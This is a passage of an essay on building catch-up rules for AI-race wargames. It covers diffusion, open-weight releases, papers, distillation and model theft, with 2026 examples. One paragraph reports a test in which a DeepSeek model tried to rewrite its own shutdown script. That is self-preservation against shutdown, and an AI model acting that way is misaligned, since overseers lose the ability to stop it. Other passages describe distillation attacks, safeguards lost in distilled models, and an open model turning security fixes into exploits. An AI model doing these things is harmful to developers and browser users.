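In the two-year rounds of Intelligence Rising, diffusion this fast would wipe out almost any lead before the next round. Dividing a rate by the number of turns gives too low a figure, because each turn closes a share of a gap that earlier turns have already reduced. Closing 40 percent of the gap in a year takes 12 percent a quarter, not 10. Even with the right conversion, shorter turns reduce the resting gap somewhat, since new discoveries start to spread sooner. In the example, splitting each turn into quarters lowers the resting gap from 7.5 points to about 6.3.

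#### Followers who are too far behind

Because the rule closes a share of the gap, it gives the most help to the country furthest behind. At a closure rate of 40 percent, a country that trails by 100 points and has hardly any chips or researchers would still receive 40 points in one turn, five times what the leader discovered.

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared two rules for catch-up using the productivity of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. Under the first, countries close a fixed share of the gap, and all of them eventually grow at the same rate as the leader. The second multiplies diffusion by the ratio of the follower's level to the leader's, so catch-up is fastest when the gap is moderate, and a country too far back can keep falling behind permanently. The data favored the second rule. Under it, 27 countries had too little schooling in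 1960 to keep up with the United States, and 22 of them did fall further behind. National productivity differs greatly from frontier AI, but the mechanism seems plausible for labs as well, since a lab without enough computing power can't do much with a rival's best methods.

Their formula needs a scale with a true zero, which benchmark indices don't have. A cap on diffusion is easier to use and has a similar effect. If the follower in the example can absorb at most 2 points a turn, it falls at least a point further behind every turn once the gap passes 5. With a cap of 4 points, the gap still settles at 7.5.

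### A discount on what a rival already has

In many strategy games, a technology gets cheaper once other players have it. A general version is

cost = full cost × (1 − discount × share of players who have it).

Freeciv, a free computer game about building civilisations, calls this "tech leakage". A post in the game's forum thread *adjustable technology leak rate* gives an example of the default rule. If four of ten players know a technology and you have embassies with three of those four, you need 30 percent less research to learn it. Multiplying the reduction by a half would make it 15 percent. The embassy requirement would suit an AI game, where a team might have to keep some contact with a rival, such as through shared conferences, to benefit from what the rival knows.

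Costs can also fall with time alone. In *Research*, a design document for Imperialism Remake, the cost of a technology halves every 20 years after it first becomes available, and drops by about another 20 percent if every player already has it. The falling cost could represent the work of researchers whom no player controls.

A game that uses dice can apply the discount to the number a player needs. In Intelligence Rising, where a team with one die waits three turns on average for a 5 or a 6, a 4 could also be enough once a rival has made the discovery. The team would then succeed half the time and wait two turns. The discount does less for a team that was likely to succeed anyway:

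| Dice | Average wait, success on 5 or 6 | Average wait, success on 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 turns | 2 turns |
| 2 | 1.8 turns | 1.3 turns |
| 4 | 1.25 turns | 1.07 turns |

Giving followers a discount on research requires no extra rolls or arithmetic, and they still have to do research to benefit. The main weakness is that the gap doesn't settle at a stable size. Suppose the leader gains 8 points a turn and a follower gains 5 at full price. With a 30 percent discount, the follower gains 5 ÷ 0.7 = 7.1 points a turn, so the gap grows without limit. With a 40 percent discount, it gains 8.3 and eventually catches up. The threshold is 37.5 percent, but it rises if the leader speeds up, so a discount that was once large enough can become too small.

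Something like this may explain a complaint in another Freeciv thread, *Getting techs free once enough players have it*, where a player wrote that tech leakage is usually not enough by the later middle of the game. The player wanted everyone to get a technology free once perhaps half the players had it. A reply pointed to an effect in the game's files that gives a player any technology at least two other players have. That rule could work with four teams, but it would never apply in a race between two.

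The discount can also reveal what rivals have secretly discovered. The Freeciv bug report *Techleak can create game altering UI mishaps* describes players clicking through many technologies to see which had reduced research requirements, and so learning what the rest of the world knew. An AI game with secret research has the same problem if the adjudicator announces that a roll of 4 is now enough. The adjudicator can avoid this by rolling out of sight, or by giving the discount only for discoveries that the follower already knows about.

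### A chance of copying each turn

The last rule gives the follower a probability *p* each turn of copying a discovery. The leader then holds it alone for an average of

expected holding time = 1 ÷ *p* turns,

counting the turn in which the copying happens. At a table, the follower rolls a die for each discovery it lacks. If it copies on a 6, the average holding time is six turns, and if it copies on a 4 or higher, two turns. The half-life formula works here too, with *h* as the time by which the follower has an even chance of having copied the discovery.

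More followers shorten the leader's monopoly. If three rivals each have a one in four chance of catching up each turn, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (3/4)³, or 58 percent, and the monopoly lasts 1.7 turns on average, compared with 4 turns against a single rival. A designer who estimates *p* from how quickly the first rival matched a leader, and then gives that *p* to each of three teams, will therefore make leads much too short.

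Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000) used this kind of chance to model whole industries in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*. Each industry has two firms. The follower catches up at a rate *x* + *h*, where *x* depends on its research spending and *h* is the ease of imitation, which is higher where patents are weak. One success brings the follower level, however many steps it trails. They also tried a version in which the rate falls with each extra step the follower trails, and the firms were then level less often. A board game could apply this second rule by letting a follower copy on a roll of 4 or higher when one level behind, but only on a 6 when two levels behind.

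On average, this rule has the same effect as closing a share of the gap each turn, but its results vary more. If the follower lacks ten discoveries and has a 40 percent chance of copying each, it will typically gain about four that turn. With *p* at one in four, the follower copies a quarter of discoveries in the first turn, while the leader still holds a tenth of them after eight turns. That variation is realistic, but it causes trouble when a single discovery decides the game. The leader has a 32 percent chance of keeping that discovery for four turns, so two groups playing the same game could reach opposite conclusions about how long leads last.

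### Why followers seldom overtake

All four rules bring the follower towards the leader but not past it, because nobody can copy a discovery that hasn't been made. A fixed lag makes overtaking impossible. Under the other three rules, the follower can overtake only through its own research, and it usually has less research capacity than the leader.

Gan shows that when the follower closes a share of the gap, it never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the example, the leader could slow from 8 points a turn to 5 and stay ahead for ever, though its lead would keep shrinking. If it slowed to 4, the follower would pass it on the third turn.

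A follower that passes a paused leader may still lose the race. In one of Gan's cases, two countries agree to a three-year pause, but the follower cheats from the start while the leader waits. The follower passes the leader but then has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and finishes first.

Some evidence suggests that leaders have this kind of advantage in practice. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compared participants in innovation competitions and found that current record holders went on breaking records at a nearly constant rate, while the rate for everyone else fell steeply. However, the lead among the top American AI labs has often changed hands within weeks, so a game about those labs needs some way for followers to jump ahead.

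#### What leapfrogging requires

Aghion and colleagues assume that a laggard cannot leapfrog the leader. In their model, it must first catch up and then make another discovery to take the lead, which is why they call innovation "step-by-step". They note that their results would mostly hold if a successful laggard moved slightly ahead instead of only catching up.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), asked when a follower has a real chance of taking the lead. They first modeled a race where the odds of a discovery depend only on how long a firm has been doing research. The firm that started later can still win, but it never becomes the more likely winner. If the prize is too small to cover the costs of two firms racing to the end, the later firm drops out at once, however small the head start.

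They found two changes that keep the follower in the race. The first splits research into stages, each partly decided by luck. A follower that makes the preliminary discovery first starts the second stage while the old leader is still in the first, and the old leader may even give up. Technology trees with dice already work this way. In the earlier example from Intelligence Rising, a lab with two talents beat a lab with four to a given technology 12 percent of the time. If experience at one level doesn't help with the next, each new level gives the follower another chance to overtake the leader.

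The second change is a delay before firms see each other's progress. In this version, a firm can take one step a turn or sprint two steps at more than twice the cost, and it knows only what its rival had done by the previous turn. A follower one step behind can sprint and draw level before the leader reacts. A follower two steps behind can't, so it drops out. Even being one step behind is a serious handicap. Suppose the prize is worth 20, a single step costs 1, a double step costs 3, and the leader needs one step to finish while the follower needs two. If we work out the model's equilibrium with these numbers, the leader sprints 70 percent of the time, the follower gives up 80 percent of the time, and the two tie in only 6 percent of races.

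Hidden progress can also help a leader. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can each race or pause, and whose new capabilities become visible only when deployed. The longer a firm delays deployment, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. A game can represent this by giving each lab a public score and a secret score, and letting rivals copy only from the public one. Aghion and colleagues similarly considered letting leaders shelve discoveries to keep followers from learning about them. In their calculations, some leaders did so, but never when they were only one step ahead.

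For rival labs of similar strength, an easy addition is to make research gains random. Suppose two labs each gain the result of one die per turn, and diffusion closes 40 percent of the gap before they roll:

| Gap at start of turn | Gap after diffusion | Chance that the follower ends the turn ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.6 | 42% |
| 3 points | 1.8 | 28% |
| 5 points | 3.0 | 8% |
| 7.5 points | 4.5 | 3% |

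Close rivals then swap places often and distant ones rarely do, which roughly matches the pattern among American labs and between the United States and China since 2023. Diffusion does contribute to overtaking here, because it keeps the follower close enough for a lucky draw to put it ahead.

### Rules for a short exercise and for a computer model

A two-hour exercise might have time for four or five turns. If players mainly discuss policy, as in RAND's sessions, a fixed lag is good enough and quick to explain. The adjudicator can add a turn to the lag for strong security or remove one after a theft. If players allocate researchers and roll for results, the discount is better, because it changes only the number they need to roll and gives followers a reason to keep investing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues simplified Intelligence Rising's technology tree, and a catch-up rule for a game like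 that shouldn't bring back the bookkeeping. Copying rolls are best kept for minor discoveries, because a single roll can greatly change the course of a short session.

In a computer model the arithmetic is no burden, so closing a share of the gap is the better choice. The model should update monthly, cap how much a follower can absorb, and give each lab random research gains. Copying rolls become useful here too, since the modeler can run the race thousands of times to see how long a lead lasts on average and how often it lasts two years. The modeler should also try at least two closure rates, adjusting the follower's own research so that each rate produces the same steady gap, and compare the results when a player cuts off diffusion or the leader pauses.

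## Writing rules for open-weight releases and publication

A single closure rate covers everything that passes from a leader to its rivals. That works in a computer model, but players want to decide what to share, so a game needs a separate rule for each channel. The easiest rules to write are for the channels a lab opens on purpose, by releasing a model's weights or publishing a paper.

### What passes with the weights

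Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own computers, inspect it and train it further, and the developer can't take it back. The download doesn't include the filters that a developer runs on its own servers to block dangerous requests. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without such filters and 12 percent of the time with them.

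The download doesn't include the training data. For example, *Mistral Large 3*, an entry in the European Open Source AI Index, lists the French model's weights as available but records no information about its data. This matters to anyone who wants to improve a model, because Amazon warns that training an open model further without the original data can make it worse at basic skills such as following instructions. Amazon has an interest in stressing this problem, since it sells a service that avoids it, but the worry is reasonable. With three more weeks of training, Mistral raised its newer Large 4 from 28 to 41 percent on a test of command-line work. An outsider without Mistral's data would probably improve the model less in the same time.

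The recipient also has to supply the chips to run the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download that takes considerable computing power to run, according to the newsletter Interconnected. Building such a model takes far more. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 Nvidia chips for about two months. A company can run the finished model on a few servers.

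A game therefore needs two separate scores for each player, one for the best system it can run and one for the best system it could build by itself. The rules below call the second score know-how. An open release immediately raises every rival's first score to the releaser's level but doesn't change their know-how. The releaser loses its capability lead but is still ahead in building the next system.

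Some releases include more than the weights. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* lists a technical report, fast code for parts of the model, and tools for running AI agents at scale. A game can treat such a package as an open release and a paper published in the same turn.

### What passes with a paper

A paper gives rivals a method, but they still have to supply the data, the chips and the work. Moonshot AI published two of K3's main design changes before it launched the model. *Kimi K3* credits the new design with making training about 2.5 times as efficient as for the company's previous model. If rivals could copy the whole improvement, a lab with 100,000 chips would gain the equivalent of 150,000 more, while a lab with 1,000 chips would gain the equivalent of 1,500. Papers are therefore most useful to rivals that already have a lot of computing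 power, unlike open weights, which most help players that could never have built the model.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would like AI companies to publish more of their general science. They describe disclosure today as minimal, and point out that OpenAI gave details of GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020 and that Google published detailed findings in 2022 on how capability depends on computing power and data. They think more publication would hardly change the balance between the leading labs in the United States and China, because those labs already know most of this science. They make an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. A game can model this by letting a paper help a rival only if it describes something the rival hasn't yet discovered.

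### What passes with the news alone

Even if a lab keeps its methods secret, rivals learn from its products what is possible. scaling01 suggests that catching up is easier than pushing the frontier partly because followers can see which direction to take. The dice rules in Intelligence Rising illustrate how much this could help. Suppose a lab has four talents and four plausible approaches to a problem, and only one approach works. With one talent on each approach, the lab has a 33 percent chance of success in a turn. If a rival's product reveals which approach works, the lab can put all four talents on it and raise that chance to 80 percent.

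OpenAI's o1 is the best-known case. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a "reasoning" model that works through a long chain of thought before it answers. The company hid the full chain of thought from users and published no recipe. But it did reveal that it had used reinforcement learning, and it showed a chart on which accuracy rose with more training and with more time to think. Other developers soon had reasoning models of their own:

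| Date | Model | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview | 69 |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview (open weights) | 77 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (open weights and a paper) | 130 |

By DeepSeek's own figures, its November preview solved 52.5 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition for American school students, compared with 44.6 percent for o1-preview. In January, R1 solved 79.8 percent, and the finished version of o1 solved 79.2 percent. OpenAI had released that version on 5 December, so R1 matched it in 46 days. A rule about news, however, should measure the delay from September, when OpenAI first showed what the method could do. That delay was a little over four months.

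DeepSeek was unusually well placed to act on the news. It had published its own reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, and that December it finished training V3, the large model underlying R1, on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia chips. OpenAI later alleged that DeepSeek had also trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek may have benefited from more than the news. A game should give the benefit of news only to players who are already close behind.

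R1 also shows how much faster an idea spreads when its method is published. DeepSeek explained in its paper that rewarding a model for correct answers to checkable problems was enough to teach it to reason. A model trained this way, without worked examples, improved from 15.6 to 71 percent on the same competition. Four days after the release, the Berkeley researcher Jiayi Pan posted TinyZero, which reproduced the effect in a small model on number puzzles for under $30. TinyZero was far from rivaling o1, but it suggests that a good paper can cut the time needed to understand a discovery from months to days.

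### Who released in 2026, and who stopped

Companies in three countries made large open-weight releases in the second half of 2026. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and released the weights by 27 July. Mistral offered a preview of Large 4 on 6 October and planned to spend three weeks testing it with developers, security experts and governments. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the release on 29 October. Amazon announced Ergo and released its weights on 1 December. The few weeks between selling a model and releasing its weights are too brief to matter unless a game's turns are very short.

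How much rivals gain from an open-weight release depends on the task. According to Amazon (2026), Ergo scored 74 percent on DeepSWE, a public programming test, slightly ahead of the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored 71. On Amazon's private set of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. Anyone who downloads Ergo gets close to the best available performance on short programming jobs, but far below the best closed system's performance on long ones. If a game tracks skills separately, an open release should raise rivals only to the released model's level in each skill.

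Meanwhile, some Chinese developers, most clearly Alibaba, have become more cautious about releasing the weights of their best models. When Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August, it promised to release the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, came out on 16 November with closed weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba didn't raise the price when it made this change. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), while overseas customers paid $2 for its predecessor.

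DeepSeek still describes itself as committed to open weights, but on 3 December it published a policy that makes its best models harder to release. It compares each new model with the strongest open model and with the leading closed ones in four areas of risk, such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. ChinaTechNews describes three levels:

| Level | The new model's dangerous capabilities | Condition for releasing the weights |
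|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open model, but below the leading closed ones | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Proof of a safety margin, and the committee's approval |

An L1 release gives rivals no dangerous capability that they couldn't already download. The policy is therefore strictest about the releases that would most help rivals catch up. Because it relies on expert judgment instead of fixed limits, how strict the policy will be in practice is hard to predict. 刘 (2026) notes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee includes product and operations staff as well as safety and legal staff.

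The Chinese government could also intervene. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access. Later that month, Xi Jinping called for openness in a speech, and some observers thought this settled the matter. Webster (2026) disagrees in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, because Xi also demanded "security and controllability" in the same speech. Webster concludes that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance these demands with openness.

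So far this amounts to one closed flagship, one stricter policy and some talk. Since July, Moonshot has released an even stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. A game set in late 2026 should let Chinese labs choose each turn whether to release their best models, rather than assume that they always will or that they have stopped. It should also let a government use a policy action to forbid a release.

### Why a lab would release

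If a game rewards players only for having the best AI, they have no reason to give a model away. Real companies give models away for other reasons, which a game can also reward.

One reason to release a model's weights is to win customers. Some organisations want to run AI on their own machines or adapt it to their own data, and Amazon presents Ergo as a response to these requests. The releaser can still charge for hosting the model. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) points out that Amazon could win cloud customers who want to run Ergo on Amazon's chips. The licence can also bring in money. Companies that offer K3 as a service and have more than $20 million in yearly revenue must make a separate agreement with Moonshot, and Ergo's licence has a similar clause. Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", since almost every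 cloud company exceeds it. Willison (2026) found seven companies already offering K3 on 27 July, most at the same price as Moonshot.

A popular open model can also become a standard, because developers who have built products on it have a reason to choose its next version. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) reports more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Downloads are a poor measure of how many users a model has, because one team's software can download the same model many times. Developers have also built more than 300,000 other models on top of Qwen.

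Governments care about prestige as much as companies do. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* promoted K3 as a local achievement. Mistral describes its model as a foundation for "sovereign AI", which appeals to European institutions that don't want to depend on American or Chinese suppliers.

Finally, a follower can use a free model to undercut the leader. Epoch AI described R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. An investor quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* expects open models to take market share and future revenue from closed American ones. A company with few sales of its own to lose has the strongest motive to release a model for this reason.

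Each of these motives can have its own reward. The sizes below are for a game in which the leading lab earns 6 budget points a turn from selling access to its AI:

| Motive | Reward for an open release |
|---|---|
| Customers | 2 budget points this turn, if the model is the best open one from its country |
| Standards | 1 budget point next turn, if it is the best open model anywhere |
| Prestige | 1 point of soft power, if it is the best open model anywhere |
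| Undercutting | The leading seller of closed AI loses 2 budget points this turn, if it is no more than 10 points of capability ahead |

The customer reward depends on the developer's country because some buyers avoid foreign models. Amazon reported that Ergo scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro on several tests, but Amazon could still pitch the model to businesses that wanted an American one.

A release can also harm everyone. Epoch AI gave an open model, GLM-5.3, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. In a game with a score for global stability, like Intelligence Rising, the adjudicator could take off a point when a lab releases an open model with far stronger cyber skills than earlier ones.

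### A rule card for secrecy, papers and open weights

The card below is for games with six-month turns, which are long enough for a close follower to act on news, as DeepSeek did after o1. A lab chooses one row each time it finishes a new system.

| Choice | What every rival gains | When | What the lab earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Nothing while the system stays in-house. Once it is on sale, 1 point of know-how for rivals no more than 10 points behind | Next turn | Income from selling access |
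| Published | Know-how equal to half the rival's own research for the turn | Next turn | Income from selling access, and 1 talent |
| Open weights | Use of a system at the lab's level, for any rival with enough chips to run it. No know-how | At once | The release rewards, but no income from selling access to this system |

The rule that publishing earns a player talent is based on the paper card in Intelligence Rising. How much a published paper helps a rival depends on the rival's own research, because a method is more useful to a lab with the resources to use it. The numbers are guesses to adjust in playtests, though the delays are better supported than the amounts.

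Under the market rules, the best system on sale earns 6 budget points a turn, and any other system that scores within 10 points of it earns 4. A system that scores no higher than the best open model earns nothing, because customers can get something at least as good for free. A lab that loses 2 budget points does 1 point less research in the next turn.

### One turn with three players

Suppose the leader scores 160, a close second 156 and a distant third 130. Their research adds 8, 6 and 2 points a turn. Nobody has released an open model yet, and the third has enough chips to run one but sells nothing. The leader's choice has these results:

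| Leader's choice | Second gains | Third gains | Leader's income | Second's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, but on sale | 1 point of know-how | Nothing | 6 | 4 |
| Published | 3 points of know-how | 1 point of know-how | 6, and 1 talent | 4 |
| Open weights | A system 4 points better | A system 30 points better | 2, and 1 soft power | 0 |

A paper helps the second-place player most, while an open release helps the third-place player by far the most. An open release gives the second-place player a slightly better system to use, but that player can no longer sell its own. Losing 4 budget points cuts its research from 6 points to 4, so it ends the next turn at 160, level with the free model, and again earns nothing. It has to wait one more turn before it has something to sell.

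This market rule is probably too harsh. Stan reports that Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on one test of command-line work, compared with 67.2 for the open Kimi K3.1, and Alibaba still expects people to pay for Qwen. Customers also care about price, support and skills that a single test doesn't cover. A designer who wants a milder effect could leave the second with 1 or 2 of its 4 budget points.

The rewards should also give followers more reason to release than leaders. Over the release turn and the next one, an open release costs the leader 3 budget points, because the leader earns 2 and then 7 instead of 6 each turn. A release by the second-placed player costs it only 1 budget point, takes 2 from the leader and earns it a point of soft power. The third-placed player has no sales to lose and gains 3 budget points, though its model is too weak to help anyone else. Followers will therefore release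 more often than leaders, as they do in reality.

A ruthless leader might still release its best model, since the second loses 8 budget points over the same two turns and the leader loses only 3. But the third then gets a system as good as the leader's. The leader may accept that if the third is a company from a friendly country, but if the third works for a rival state, the leader's government has a good reason to use a policy action to stop the release.

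The third's gain lasts only if someone keeps releasing models. It can run a system that scores 160, but its know-how is still 130 and grows by 2 points a turn, so it would need more than seven years to build anything better by itself. If the leader keeps its later models closed, the third is 30 points behind again after four turns, or two years. Without the release, it would have been more than 50 points behind by then. A player who relies on open weights should still worry when their developer starts to close its best models.

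## Writing rules for distillation and theft

A leader that publishes nothing and keeps its weights private can still lose ground, because rivals can learn from the models it sells and steal models it hasn't put on sale. Rivals usually learn from a model on sale through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Distillation is controversial when a company distils a competitor's model without permission.

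### How distillation works

Suppose a follower wants a better programming model. It writes or collects many programming tasks, sends them to the leader's model (the teacher) and saves the answers. It throws out the bad ones, such as programs that fail their tests, and trains its own model (the student) on the rest. The student reads a task and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time, and training adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's tokens more likely. With enough examples, the student starts to answer new tasks much like the teacher. The follower can then improve the student further with reinforcement learning.

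The reasoning that a teacher model writes before its answer is often the most valuable part of its output, so Anthropic and OpenAI hide or summarise it. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic trained one student on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries. The first scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, and the second scored 71.8 percent. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI also found that full reasoning made students better at coding and defensive security. These comparisons measure only the gain from using full reasoning instead of summaries, which is smaller than the total gain from distillation.

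Distillation can improve a follower's model in subjects beyond those the follower asks about. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about either. The teacher's safeguards, however, don't carry over to the student.

Distillation also reveals little about how the leader built the teacher. The follower gets a large set of good answers, but not the leader's training data, code or failed experiments, so it needs its own research to build anything better than the teacher. It needs chips to train on the answers, and Anthropic argues that limits on chip sales to China therefore restrict distillation too.

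Above all, the follower needs a model it can query. The Chinese company MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours when Anthropic released it during MiniMax's distillation campaign. But Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use.

### What American companies alleged in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed attempts to extract their models' abilities. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude.

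Anthropic made a larger accusation on 10 June, in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren that eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes. It attributed 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks to people linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab. The letter warned that this would help Chinese companies reach the cyber skills of Mythos Preview sooner, Lawfare reports. In September, Anthropic published figures for five developers:

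| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

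Alibaba's total overlaps with the figure in the June letter, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice. The totals are also a poor guide to how much each developer gained. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

The US government supports the accusations. By May, the White House science office had published a memo on distillation and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill against it, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese developers in a joint advisory and called distillation the core of their strategy. The agencies advised American labs to look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share what they learn. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses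 top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, as Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

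The companies making these accusations compete with the ones they accuse, and Anthropic also campaigns for tighter limits on chip sales to China. Outsiders can't easily check the counts, because they come from the companies' own records. The agencies' advisory gives the accusations some support, but its details need careful reading. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out seven months after the original R1, so the list must either cover later versions or contain mistakes.

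### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

No research has settled how much Chinese developers gain from distillation, which the newsletter Interconnects called "the core question" in February. The agencies say that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but give no figure in months or points. SCSP, an American think tank that wants stronger protection for the US lead, concedes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that "convergence does not establish causation". Benchmark scores can't separate what Chinese engineers achieved by themselves from what they copied.

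The timing suggests that distillation is only part of the explanation. By SCSP's reading of the Epoch index, the gap between the two countries fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. Most of those 16 months came before the earliest campaigns in the agencies' advisory, which date from late 2024. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while the alleged campaigns continued. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, though, and the later widening could reflect faster American progress.

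Anthropic makes the much stronger claim that stopping distillation and closing loopholes in chip controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. We can check this roughly with the earlier numbers, in which China starts 9 points behind and both countries gain 14 points a year. At that rate, a 12-month lead is 14 points and a 24-month lead is 28. For China to fall that far behind in two years, its yearly gain would have to shrink by 2.5 to 9.5 points. Losing 2.5 points, about a sixth of its progress, seems plausible. Losing 9.5, about two thirds, is hard to believe from stopping distillation alone, though losing access to chips would add to the effect.

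New defences may eventually provide better evidence of how much distillation matters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early results suggesting that distillers now collect 90 to 99 percent less data. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. If distillation matters a lot, Chinese progress should slow in the months after these changes. The US-China gap on the Artificial Analysis index widened in late 2026, but American scores jumped at the same time and the index changed, so it is too early to tell whether the defences slowed Chinese progress.

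### Theft of weights and of research secrets

Theft can happen before a model is released. A thief can take the model's weights, which let it run the leader's system, or research secrets such as training methods and experimental results, which help it build its own. Stolen weights are similar to an open-weight release with a single recipient, except that the leader may never have meant to sell the model. Secrets are useful only to a thief with the means to apply them. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia gains little because it has no major AI project of its own.

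The AI Futures Project's exercise starts from a theft in the same scenario. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, develops a model, Agent-2, and keeps it in-house, partly because it seems dangerous and partly to use it for research. Chinese spies steal the weights in February 2027. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little immediate damage, and tightens OpenBrain's security.

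The theft closes the gap at once, but OpenBrain pulls ahead again. In March its researchers and thousands of copies of Agent-2 make the advances that lead to Agent-3, while the Chinese company DeepCent is still working to run Agent-2 efficiently. DeepCent has about half OpenBrain's computing power and progresses about half as fast. By August it is two months behind.

A simple calculation gives a similar result. Suppose both companies start level after the theft, and OpenBrain gains 2 points a month and DeepCent 1:

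| Months after the theft | OpenBrain's gain | DeepCent's gain | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 points | 3 points | 3 points | 1.5 months |
| 6 | 12 points | 6 points | 6 points | 3 months |
| 12 | 24 points | 12 points | 12 points | 6 months |

The scenario's two-month lag is a little shorter than the three months in the table, perhaps because one remaining spy keeps sending research secrets to China for several months. DeepCent was about six months behind in early 2026, so on these numbers it would be that far behind again about a year after a successful theft.

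That year depends on DeepCent being able to improve the stolen model. Its spies had been collecting OpenBrain's research secrets for years, which presumably helps. A thief that could run Agent-2 but not repeat the research behind it would stay at the same level while OpenBrain moved on at full speed. It would be six months behind again after only six months.

### A rule card for distillation and theft

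Like the card for open weights and papers, these rules use six-month turns and give each player one score for the system it can run and another for its know-how.

| | Distillation | Stolen weights | Stolen secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the follower needs | A released model, and chips | A successful theft, and chips | A successful theft, and at least 4 points of research a turn |
| What it gains | Know-how equal to a quarter of its gap to the best released model, but no more than its own research for the turn | Use of the victim's best system, released or not | Know-how equal to half its gap to the victim |
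| When | By the end of the turn | At once | Next turn |
| Effect on its research speed | None | None | None |

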